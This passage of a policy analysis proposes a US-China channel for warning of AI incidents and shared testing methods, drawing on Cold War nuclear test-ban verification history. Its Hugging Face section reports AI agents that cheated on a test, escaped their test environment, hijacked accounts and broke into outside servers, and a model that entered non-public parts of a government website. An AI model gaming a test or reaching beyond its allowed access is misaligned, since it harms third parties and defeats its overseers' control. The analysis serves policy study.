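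Incident reporting avoids most of these problems. It is a protocol, and it is useful even without any limit on AI. Bucknall and colleagues include a common definition of an "AI incident" among the things rivals could write together. The leaders have already approved incident reporting.

### Designing an incident channel

Setting up a telephone number is the easy part of creating an incident channel, but the governments also have to agree on when to use it and on five other matters that determine whether a warning is useful.

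The two countries use "loss of control" differently, so the rule for when to send a warning should describe events that an engineer can recognise. A workable rule would require a warning when a model's actions have reached systems outside its developer's control and could harm the other country or look like an attack on it. The duty to warn should apply before anyone knows whose model it was, because finding out can take days.

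The rule also needs a standard of proof. Suppose a needless warning does 1 unit of harm, in wasted work and embarrassment, and failing to warn of a real danger does 20. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, a warning is worthwhile when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* exceeds about 5 percent. Officials who wait until they are fairly sure will wait much too long. But if a warning counts as an admission of fault, a needless one does more harm, and at 10 units the threshold rises to 33 percent. The agreement should therefore state that a warning is not an admission of fault.

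To send incident warnings, each government needs one office, in whichever agency, with staff on duty at all hours who can send a first warning without a minister's approval. The staff also need information to send. The Center for American Progress cites a Reuters report that Washington floated a proposal for American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. Engineers could warn each other faster than governments can. But companies have reasons to keep quiet about their failures, and a general could not tell from a competitor's message whether he was under attack.

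**What it contains.** A short form in both languages, agreed in advance, would save time and prevent arguments over translation. It could cover:

- when the event began and when someone noticed it;
- what kinds of systems it has reached, and in which countries;
- whether the sender knows whose model is responsible;
- whether the model is still active;
- what the sender is doing, and what the recipient should check;
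- when the next message will come.

The sender would leave out the model's code, the details of any flaw the model exploited and the victim's data, because none of these helps the recipient decide whether it is under attack.

When an incident warning arrives, a computer at the receiving office should acknowledge it automatically, and a duty officer should confirm within, say, 30 minutes that a person has read it. If no confirmation arrives, the sender should repeat the warning through the embassy and then through a military line. Acknowledging a warning should not mean accepting what it says. Both sides should also test the link regularly. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 as a text link, and the operators have long sent each other test messages every hour.

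The recipient of a warning could send written questions within a day, and technical staff from both sides could speak within three days. The sender would have to provide a fuller written account within about a month. The recipient would have no right to inspect a laboratory or demand a copy of the model, because either right would make governments reluctant to warn at all.

Follow-up questions also partly protect against abuse of the channel. A government could attack its rival and then use the channel to blame a runaway model. Asking when the sender stopped the model and what the model had been doing beforehand would make that lie harder to sustain, because an honest sender could answer. A careful liar could prepare answers too, so a warning should never oblige the recipient to stop its own investigation.

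The two governments could promise to restrict each incident warning to named offices, publish nothing from it without consent, and not use it as grounds for sanctions. Neither could check that the other had kept these promises, so duty officers should assume that intelligence agencies will read every warning, and should leave out anything that would help an attacker.

### What the governments had settled by December 2026

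In EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent describes a line either government could use to quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models. This is an American account, and it goes further than the texts the two governments published in September.

| Part of the design | Publicly settled by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | No. Bessent speaks of serious incidents, with no threshold |
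| Sender | Partly. Either government may warn, but neither has named an office |
| Contents | No |
| Confirmation of receipt | No |
| Follow-up | No |
| Protection of information | No |

Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes, that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond. Bessent's wording also leaves a gap, because a duty to report incidents involving one's own models does not apply while nobody knows whose model is involved, which is when a misunderstanding is most likely.

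### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They reached the open internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and broke in to get it. The immediate damage was limited.

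There had been warning signs for weeks. Agents from OpenAI had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided not to stop the test. The agents also got into accounts belonging to other companies' customers.

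The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?* (2026), drawing on Reuters, dates the start of the escape attempts to about 9 July and the entry into Hugging Face's servers to between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced an unusually automated attack, which it had already reported to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its own agent had done it, and said so publicly on 21 July.

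Both companies are Western, but China had an interest in the matter because Chinese developers publish many of their open-weight models on Hugging Face. With the channel in place, the two governments could have exchanged messages like these.

| Date | What people knew | From Washington | From Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI had an alert about a test | Nothing, unless OpenAI had reported it | Nothing |
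| 16 July | Hugging Face had suffered an automated attack from an unknown source | A first warning: developers in both countries should check their files; the source is unknown and the message accuses nobody | Confirmation of receipt; whether Chinese networks had seen similar activity; whether any Chinese laboratory had lost track of a test |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models were responsible | An update: the source was a company's test; whether the models had stopped; what other services they had reached | Questions about Chinese users' accounts and files |
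| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report | A fuller account, including the missed signs | What Chinese laboratories had found when they checked their own test environments |

Under a rule that requires a warning only once the source of an attack is known, the first warning would have come on 21 July, ten days after the earliest possible date of the break-in. Under the broader rule, which doesn't require a known source, it would have come on 16 July. Those five days matter because people may easily suspect a foreign government when a highly automated attack is unexplained.

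An earlier warning would have depended on OpenAI. Booth notes that the company had no legal duty to disclose the incident. California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident far below that level could still alarm another country. For the channel to work, Washington first needs a lower reporting threshold at home, and Beijing needs to know that its laboratories will report a failed test to the duty office. Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak overlap on disclosure rules, among other subjects.

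A second case crossed a border. EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia, as an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack. A Chinese ministry that found an American model inside its network would not have that reassurance. It would be far more likely to believe the intrusion was an accident if it were told so before discovering the intrusion itself.

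The two governments could also use the channel to share lessons after an incident. The Center for American Progress urged the United States to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and to let the Chinese delegation ask questions. OpenAI had already published its report, so the briefing would have revealed little new information. Any laboratory would be interested in the finding, reported by Sabin, that during a training run OpenAI had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by unintended methods, which may have taught them to try more.

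### The call that China did not take

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The US Defense Secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries had set up for crises. Kimmel recounts that China's military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry said afterwards that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

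Better equipment would not have solved the problem, but a written message might have worked somewhat better. A minister who takes a call during a confrontation has to respond at once, and colleagues may see answering as a concession. A duty officer can confirm receipt of a form without conceding anything. Under the design, Austin's message would have reached a Chinese office, and Washington would have known that it had.

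But Beijing could still have declined to answer, so a warning should be useful even without a reply. "We are shutting down these servers at 14:00" gives the recipient useful information whether or not it responds, while "please call us" does not. Neither government should treat silence as a sign of guilt, since Beijing has been silent before for reasons of protocol and pride.

A more serious weakness is that a warning channel works only if the government responsible is willing to use it. China said that the balloon was a civilian craft that had blown off course. If so, Beijing could easily have warned Washington days before the United States shot it down. If it was spying, as Washington said, Beijing would not have reported it through any channel. Similarly, governments may report a company's AI accident, but they are unlikely to report an accident with a model that an intelligence agency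 was using to break into foreign networks.

Regular use could make refusal less likely. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Their militaries have such a habit on maritime safety, when politics allows. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that their maritime working group met from 18 to 20 November, while Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen. The officers reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft over the past year, and chose topics for 2027.

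An AI working group could do the same with incidents. Four times a year, the duty offices could exchange minor cases and a test message, and engineers could discuss which cases should have triggered a warning. These real examples would refine the definition, so diplomats would not have to perfect it in advance. Politics could still disrupt the channel, as China's suspension of the maritime talks in 2022 showed. The governments should keep the duty offices separate from the meetings, so that cancelling a meeting does not close the line.

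### Shared testing methods

Both governments may want to know whether a new model is dangerous, but a test score means little unless they know how the testers got it. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. A laboratory that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10 percent, while one that allows ten and counts any success will report about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An official comparing the two reports might conclude that one country's model was much more dangerous, even though both laboratories had tested the same model.

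A shared testing method specifies in advance the version of the model, the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, and how graders decide whether the model has succeeded. Bessent expects the two governments to compare how they review models before release, which is less specific than agreeing on a shared method. They could describe their procedures to each other for years without producing comparable results.

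The best existing model is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a network of government testing bodies that ten members formed in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members at the time were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China.

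| Exercise | Participants | Design | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Led by the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore | One open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, tested on general knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages | Small differences in method could change the results |
| February 2025 | Network members including Singapore and Japan | Two open-weight models, more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, and five kinds of harm, such as violent crime and privacy violations | Safeguards varied with the language and type of harm, and automated graders did not always agree with people |
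| July 2025 | All the members except the United States; Singapore led on fraud and data leaks, the United Kingdom on cybersecurity | Open and closed models carried out multi-step tasks from public tests | Mostly lessons about how to run such tests; the participants did not set out to rank models |

Bucknall and colleagues note that the testers in the 2024 pilot used Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, software that the two members had already built. The American and British institutes went further that December and jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release.

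The findings suggest that using tests in an agreement could be difficult. Friendly institutes that were trying to get the same answer still had trouble. Rivals would have the same technical trouble, and each might suspect the other of causing it on purpose.

American and Chinese testers could reuse much of this design. Open-weight models make good test subjects because both sides can download identical copies, and neither has to give the other access to a laboratory. The testers could pick one model from each country, write a common procedure, run it separately, and then exchange scores and records of what the models did. Harmless tasks would be enough to begin with, since the purpose is to find out why the results differ.

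American and Chinese testers would need enough tasks to tell a real difference from chance. Suppose the American team finds that a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, and the Chinese team, using another sample of 100, finds that it refuses 70. The gap of 10 percentage points is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. With 1,000 requests each and the same percentages, the gap would be more than five times its standard error, and the teams would have to look for a difference in method.

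Language would be a sensible second subject. Mandarin was one of the ten languages in the 2025 exercise, though no Chinese institute took part. Chinese testers could judge whether a translated request sounds natural and whether the model has really refused it. American testers could do the same for English versions of Chinese tests. The two teams would have to choose harms that both countries recognise, such as fraud, and leave out political speech. They should also keep the most effective prompts private, because criminals could use a list of requests that a model refuses in one language but answers in another.

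The United States and China could not test models together before release. The British and American institutes could do so with o1 because OpenAI agreed and the two governments already share secrets. American companies will not give Chinese officials an unreleased model, and a Chinese company would be just as unwilling to give one to Americans. Each country would also have to run tests for biological and cyber dangers in its own facilities. The two sides could compare the rules of these tests and perhaps the kind of result that would make them hold a model back, but each would have to trust the scores the other reported.

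Sheehan's question about containment may be the best subject for useful technical work between these extremes. Each side could put the same open-weight model in its own test environment, plant a harmless file outside it, and record whether the model reaches the file. The engineers could exchange success rates and general lessons without revealing the flaws that let the model out. They could also test whether the model behaves differently when it is more obvious that it is being tested, which would help both countries judge how much to trust their own safety tests.

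## What past technical exchanges between rivals achieved

Engineers from rival countries have compared instruments and shared data before, most extensively during the effort to ban nuclear tests, which ran from 1957 to 1996 and included official expert groups, private projects and joint experiments. That effort is the best available test of whether the bottom-up approach can produce agreements that leaders would not otherwise have reached.

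### The 1958 Conference of Experts

By the mid-1950s, fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests had created public pressure for a ban. Washington wanted to agree on a monitoring system before a ban, and Moscow wanted the reverse. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the historian Barth describes technical talks as part of a search for small steps out of this impasse.

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed such talks in April 1958. Khrushchev refused at first, arguing that a test ban was a political question, but accepted in May. The two governments misunderstood each other from the start. Eisenhower had called technical studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow. The Americans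 meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible.

The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville describes the conference as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. The Americans sent scientists and three fairly junior diplomats as observers, while the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

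The delegates soon agreed that they could detect explosions in the atmosphere and the oceans. Underground explosions were harder because they can look like earthquakes. The experts knew of one way to tell them apart, based on which way the ground first moves at distant stations. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every station, while an earthquake should make it first move down at some of them. The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier in September 1957. Its explosive yield was 1.7 kilotons, equal to 1,700 tons of TNT.

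| Proposal | Monitoring posts | What it was meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | Detect atmospheric tests, leaving underground tests to existing seismic stations |
| American study | About 650 | Identify 90% of underground events of 1 kiloton or more |
| British | 160–170 on land, plus ten ships | Identify 90% of underground events of 5 kilotons or more |

The conference based its recommendation on the British plan. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining 10 percent of events above 5 kilotons. The Soviet experts estimated that there would be 20 of these a year, and the Americans estimated 100. The experts did not settle who would order an inspection, but they agreed on the outline of a worldwide monitoring system in less than two months, and diplomats began negotiating a treaty on 31 October.

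### How new data divided the experts

The United States ran another test series, Hardtack II, just before those negotiations began. James Fisk, who had led the Western experts, told officials in Washington that the new data were much more reliable than Rainier's, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told Tsarapkin that the threshold for identifying 90 percent of events with the Geneva system was about 20 kilotons, not 5. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, estimated that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion.

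American physicists then calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Soviet negotiators asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend time and money on ways to cheat. The question was unfair, since anyone who designs a monitoring system has to study evasion. But AI specialists who study how to defeat a monitoring device should expect a rival to ask it too.

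A second group of experts met in November and December 1959 to examine the new data. Barth, who read the transcripts, found that they argued about the quality of the seismographs, which measurements to leave out, and how strong a signal an explosion of a given size produces. Each side fitted its own formula to the American tests, where *M* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons:

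- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The table compares the two with a formula for the Nevada test site that Richards and Zavales take from a 1981 study. The comparison is rough because seismologists changed how they measure magnitude.

| Yield | American formula | Soviet formula | 1981 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.92 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.49 |
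| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 4.97 |

The American and Soviet teams nearly agreed about large explosions but disagreed most about small ones, the ones in dispute. The Americans calculated that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet scientists calculated 3,000. The true relationship between an explosion's size and its seismic strength seems to have been about halfway between the two teams' formulas.

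Barth concludes that each scientist's position matched his nationality, but found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. The American instructions did not tell anyone to emphasise disagreement, and Hans Bethe defended the cavity theory even though he was a prominent American supporter of a test ban. There were so few data that competent scientists could defend either formula, and everyone knew which government each formula helped. Technical groups therefore have a better chance of agreeing on a measurement if they work on it before a treaty depends on the result.

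The dispute also damaged trust. The Soviet delegation treated the 1958 report as a binding agreement, so American revisions looked like an attempt to escape it. Including margins of error and a revision date in the report might have prevented some of this damage.

In 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to a partial nuclear test ban that would have been stricter for the Soviet Union, though neither government knew it. The United States proposed banning underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which American experts thought was equivalent to about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the figure but not the inspections that went with it. Seismologists later found that 4.75 corresponded to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site, because seismic waves lose more of their strength beneath Nevada.

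### The 1963 treaty

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and growing alarm about fallout brought the governments back towards agreement. Scientists supplied at least one idea. At a London meeting of Pugwash, an unofficial forum for scientists from East and West, three Americans and three Soviets suggested monitoring tests with sealed automatic seismic stations. The Soviet government adopted the idea, but the governments could not agree on the number of stations or inspections.

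In July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a treaty that left out underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on a text ten days later. The American team included one seismologist, Frank Press, but Soviet officials said that all his counterparts were unavailable. The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It contained no monitoring system, so each country relied on its own instruments.

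The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* credits Pugwash with laying the groundwork for the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Pugwash's unofficial meetings may well have helped, and so may the experts' agreement in 1958 that atmospheric tests were easy to detect. But the leaders reached a deal by leaving out underground tests, which the experts had spent most of their time on.

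Richards and Zavales think doubts about seismic monitoring were a major reason countries didn't agree to a complete ban. Opposition in the US Senate might have prevented one anyway. Over the next three decades, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, and the treaty did little to slow weapons development.

Those doubts turned out to be exaggerated. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like 5-kiloton explosions, and the true number was about zero. In the 1960s seismologists learned to tell earthquakes from explosions by comparing surface waves with waves that travel through the Earth's interior. When the interior waves are equally strong, an earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large as an explosion's. By the late 1960s, monitoring was as good as Washington had wanted in 1963, although nobody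 had built the Geneva network. The failed talks helped, because the US Defense Department responded to them by increasing research funding for seismology more than thirtyfold.

### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

The next agreement started with leaders. President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wanted something to sign at their Moscow summit in July 1974, and they settled on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount in *The Politics of Verification* that the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the figure to 150 because the Secretary of Defense insisted. Verification played little part in the choice, since seismic stations abroad could monitor all three limits.

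Both governments said they were observing the treaty, but the US Senate did not approve it until 1990. In the meantime, American officials accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Their calculations relied on data from Nevada, where tests produce weaker signals than tests of the same size elsewhere. For an American test in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula had given a yield of 300 kilotons when the real figure was 80. In 1977 the government's scientific advisers recommended a correction for Soviet tests, but only about half as large as the data suggested.

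Officials also misrepresented the uncertainty. They said their estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Some of them told Congress that the Soviet Union could therefore test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply, but a 300-kiloton test had only about a one-in-40 chance of measuring 150 or less. Combining *n* independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, would have reduced the uncertainty to a factor of 2 raised to the power 1/√*n*, or about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three.

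Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the main obstacle to tighter limits was opposition from several US administrations. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that campaigned for a test ban. But their arithmetic is sound, and the episode shows how a government that opposes an agreement can keep asking for better verification.

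### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The NRDC tried to meet the demand for better data by placing instruments near the Soviet test site. In May 1986, its physicist Thomas Cochran and other scientists met Soviet colleagues at a Moscow workshop that the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped organise. According to Amramina and Pilipenko's *Советско-американский проект*, the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement on 28 May for three seismic stations near the site.

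Cochran (2026), in *Prequel to Megatons to Megawatts*, recalls how improvised the project was. Three foundations each gave half a million dollars. The US State Department sent a letter that neither endorsed nor opposed the trip. The Americans arrived in Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment and learned that they did not have permission to visit the test site. Cochran and Velikhov then signed a statement that the research did not require recording weapons tests, and the authorities let the team travel to a location about 180 kilometres from the test site.

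The first station opened on 9 July 1986. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes how the team placed instruments in granite, with boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep to reduce surface noise. The team wanted to measure how well seismic waves travel beneath Kazakhstan, the question behind the American accusations. It also planned three matching stations around the Nevada test site.

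The political effect came quickly. In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above 1 kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Paine, who devised the measure as a congressional aide, says in *Christopher Paine Oral History* that it surprised even supporters of a test ban. The Senate took six more years to agree to a moratorium. The 1992 law that created it also required the government to begin negotiating a complete ban.

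The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had already stopped his country's nuclear tests in August 1985, before the Americans arrived. Velikhov was one of his close advisers, and Cochran says that Velikhov used the Americans to promote Gorbachev's policy of openness. The scientists depended on a politician who wanted them there, which limits the support this case gives to Amramina and Pilipenko's claim that such groups can achieve what politicians cannot. The scientists did add evidence of Gorbachev's sincerity that members of Congress could see for themselves. In the terms of the trust game, letting foreigners put seismometers near a nuclear test site was a fairly costly signal.

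### The joint explosions of 1988

The next exchange, the Joint Verification Experiment, was official. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed at the Washington summit in December 1987 that each country would measure an explosion at the other's test site, according to the Reagan Library (1988). The Nevada test took place on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet one followed in September.

The American team favoured CORRTEX, a method in which the shock wave from an explosion crushes a cable in a hole about ten metres away. The faster the wave shortens the cable, the larger the explosion. In Nevada it gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, which suggested that the United States had broken its own limit. The Soviet news agency said that distant seismic stations had measured 140. Both results could have been reported honestly, because CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of about 1.3, so a test of 140 kilotons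 could easily produce a reading of 163.

The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the two tests with making ratification possible in 1990. The tests certainly removed the US government's objection. It is less clear whether they solved a technical problem, since a 1988 study for Congress found that well-calibrated seismic stations would be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

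CORRTEX also could not detect secret tests, because someone has to place the cable before the explosion. Van der Vink and Paine quote a former Pentagon official who wrote in 1988 that some people in the US government regarded this as an advantage, because the longer the two countries discussed a method that was useless for a complete ban, the easier it would be to put one off. American sceptics now worry that Beijing might use AI talks to delay, as some officials in Washington wanted to do with the talks on CORRTEX.

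Participants valued the personal contact most. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists mattered more than the monitoring methods.

### Preparing for the 1996 treaty

While these disputes continued, a group of scientists was designing a system to monitor a complete ban. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces the idea to two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, who decided after a 1973 meeting of specialists that occasional meetings would never produce concrete results. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. A July 1986 photograph of the group includes a Chinese expert.

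This was almost exactly the kind of technical working group that people now propose for AI. Its mandate covered only seismology and committed nobody to negotiate a treaty. It met for four weeks a year, and between meetings hundreds of people in their home countries built seismic stations and tested software. Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, attributes much of the group's success to its long mandate and stable leadership. The group had only two chairs in 20 years, and Dahlman was the second.

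| Trial | Participation | What the group tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Exchange of basic measurements, such as a signal's arrival time and strength, through data centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
| 1991 | Similar to 1984 | Exchange of full digital recordings, with a fourth data centre in Canberra |
| 1995–2000 | 60 countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | A prototype of the final system, with a single data centre |

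The third trial ran from 1 January 1995 to 20 February 2000, when the test ban organisation in Vienna took over, according to North and Stead. By then the prototype had also collected data from instruments that detect the sound of explosions underwater and in the atmosphere, and from others that detect radioactive material.

The group did this work well before governments were willing to use it. Negotiations for a complete ban began in January 1994, more than 17 years after the group's creation, and concluded in 1996. The monitoring system in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is based on a design that the group first presented in 1978. Without the group's work, negotiators would have had to invent and test such a system themselves, or sign a treaty without one. But the group could not make governments negotiate, which took the end of the Cold War and pressure from the US Congress.

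The treaty has still not entered into force, because all 44 countries it names must ratify it first. By July 2026 nine had not, including the United States, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). Von Hippel and his colleagues say every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied since 1998 anyway. The Trump administration has accused Russia and China of small secret tests, but von Hippel and his colleagues consider the seismic evidence against China ambiguous and say there is no public evidence against Russia.

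Better seismology has not persuaded the remaining countries. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business* attributes the delay to political and institutional obstacles. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo, scientists later compared recordings from a Cold War monitoring station in Norway with American and Soviet test records and found that the station had detected every test.

### Laboratory contacts after the Cold War

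The contacts from 1988 became much more useful when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Both governments feared that unpaid workers might sell nuclear material. The directors of American and Russian weapons laboratories visited one another in early 1992, and their staff later worked together to improve locks, detectors and record-keeping at Russian nuclear sites. They also prepared for the test ban by meeting in the closed Russian city of Snezhinsk in October 1998 to rehearse an inspection on paper, as described in *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise*.

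One of the most valuable results came from an unofficial workshop in Washington in October 1991. Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested to Mikhailov, by then a deputy minister, that Russia dilute the uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as fuel for power stations. The governments made the deal, and over two decades Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads. The diluted uranium supplied about half the fuel that American reactors used.

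This is the best evidence that an exchange between experts can lead to an agreement that might not have existed otherwise, because we know who proposed the idea and who received it. But Russia also earned about $17 billion, and its nearly bankrupt government had good reason to want the money. The wider cooperation lasted only as long as political relations allowed. Russia ended most of the joint work on nuclear security in late 2014, after it annexed Crimea.

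American weapons laboratories began a smaller programme with their Chinese counterparts in the mid-1990s, covering the protection of nuclear material, export controls and test ban monitoring. In 1998 the two sides demonstrated methods for guarding and accounting for nuclear material at an institute in Beijing. The exchange ended amid allegations of Chinese espionage. In May 1999 a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox alleged in a report that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads and that scientific visits had given its spies opportunities.

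Experts disputed how much China had gained. That April, intelligence analysts concluded that espionage had probably helped China's weapons programme, but they could not determine how much of its progress came from spying and how much from China's own work. Scholars at Stanford University criticised the Cox Report for factual errors and weak reasoning. The dispute hardly affected the exchange, because few officials would defend visits by Chinese weapons scientists while Congress was investigating Chinese espionage. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that May had also already led Beijing to suspend arms control talks.

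China signed the test ban treaty in 1996, while the laboratory programme was under way, but there is no good evidence that it signed because of the programme. The programme is the closest precedent for exchanges between American and Chinese AI engineers, and it suggests that an exchange needs a record of what each side disclosed, so that its defenders can answer accusations with evidence.

Starting in 2007, British and Norwegian specialists studied a problem that no treaty had yet addressed: how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm, without learning how to build a warhead, that another country had dismantled one. They developed an "information barrier", a device that measures radiation from a closed container and reports only whether the measurement matches what the inspected country declared. In a 2009 exercise with a mock warhead, Norway played the nuclear-armed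 country and Britain played the inspectors.

The work produced equipment and tested procedures, but no government has agreed to use them in a treaty. It is also weak evidence about rivals, since Britain and Norway are allies. Such preparation may still be useful later, as the seismologists' work was after 1994. In 2024 Brazil and Norway were developing a proposal for a United Nations expert group on the subject, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024).

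### A treaty that leaders drove

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 came about in nearly the opposite way. In 1981 Reagan proposed eliminating a class of land-based missiles. The talks collapsed in 1983, when the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe. They succeeded after Gorbachev took power and, in February 1987, stopped insisting that any deal also restrict American missile defences. He and Reagan signed the treaty at the December summit where they also agreed to the joint nuclear explosions.

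The INF Treaty used a great deal of technical preparation, though it did not grow out of a joint technical working group. It relied on satellite monitoring, data exchanges and inspection rules that the negotiators worked out. Inspectors needed an X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory because part of the banned SS-20 missile closely resembled part of the permitted SS-25. The scanner did not start operating until 1990, more than two years after the leaders signed the treaty. Once leaders wanted an agreement, engineers could finish some of the verification work after the signing.

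The leaders also chose a complete ban, which was easier to verify than a limit on the number of missiles because any banned missile found after the deadline was a violation. Von Hippel and colleagues note that the treaty did not require either country to destroy the warheads, because checking their destruction would have been too intrusive. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019.

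### Did technical work cause the agreements?

| Case | What came first | Did an agreement depend on the technical work? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert talks, 1958–59 | Leaders' interest in a ban | Slightly. The 1963 treaty avoided the disputed subject |
| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–96 | Technical work | Yes, for the monitoring system in the 1996 treaty |
| Seismic stations in Kazakhstan, 1986 | A change in Soviet policy | Not directly. They strengthened support in Congress for a test moratorium |
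| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | A decision by leaders | Yes, politically, for ratification in 1990 |
| US-Russian laboratories, after 1991 | The Soviet collapse | Partly. An expert proposed the uranium deal |
| US-Chinese laboratories, 1990s | Permission from both governments | No clear evidence |
| Britain and Norway, from 2007 | Technical work | No treaty so far |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | A decision by leaders | Yes, but specialists did part of the work after the leaders had agreed |

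Technical work seems to affect what an agreement contains more than whether governments reach one. The Group of Scientific Experts had working methods for years without a treaty, so good preparation was not enough. Leaders reached a major agreement, the INF Treaty, without years of joint technical exchange beforehand.

Between 1986 and 1988 the Soviet Union admitted American seismologists, signed the INF Treaty and took part in the joint nuclear tests. Gorbachev's rise explains all three better than any of them explains the others, so it is hard to tell how much the seismologists' work contributed to the treaty.

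Experts may have helped bring about that change. In *The paradox of state strength*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that an international community of disarmament advocates influenced Soviet policy on nuclear testing in the 1980s. He also finds that such advocates became less effective after 1989, even though reforms had left them freer to act. In a centralised state, an expert the leader listens to can change policy quickly. China is also highly centralised, but few outsiders know which scientists Xi listens to.

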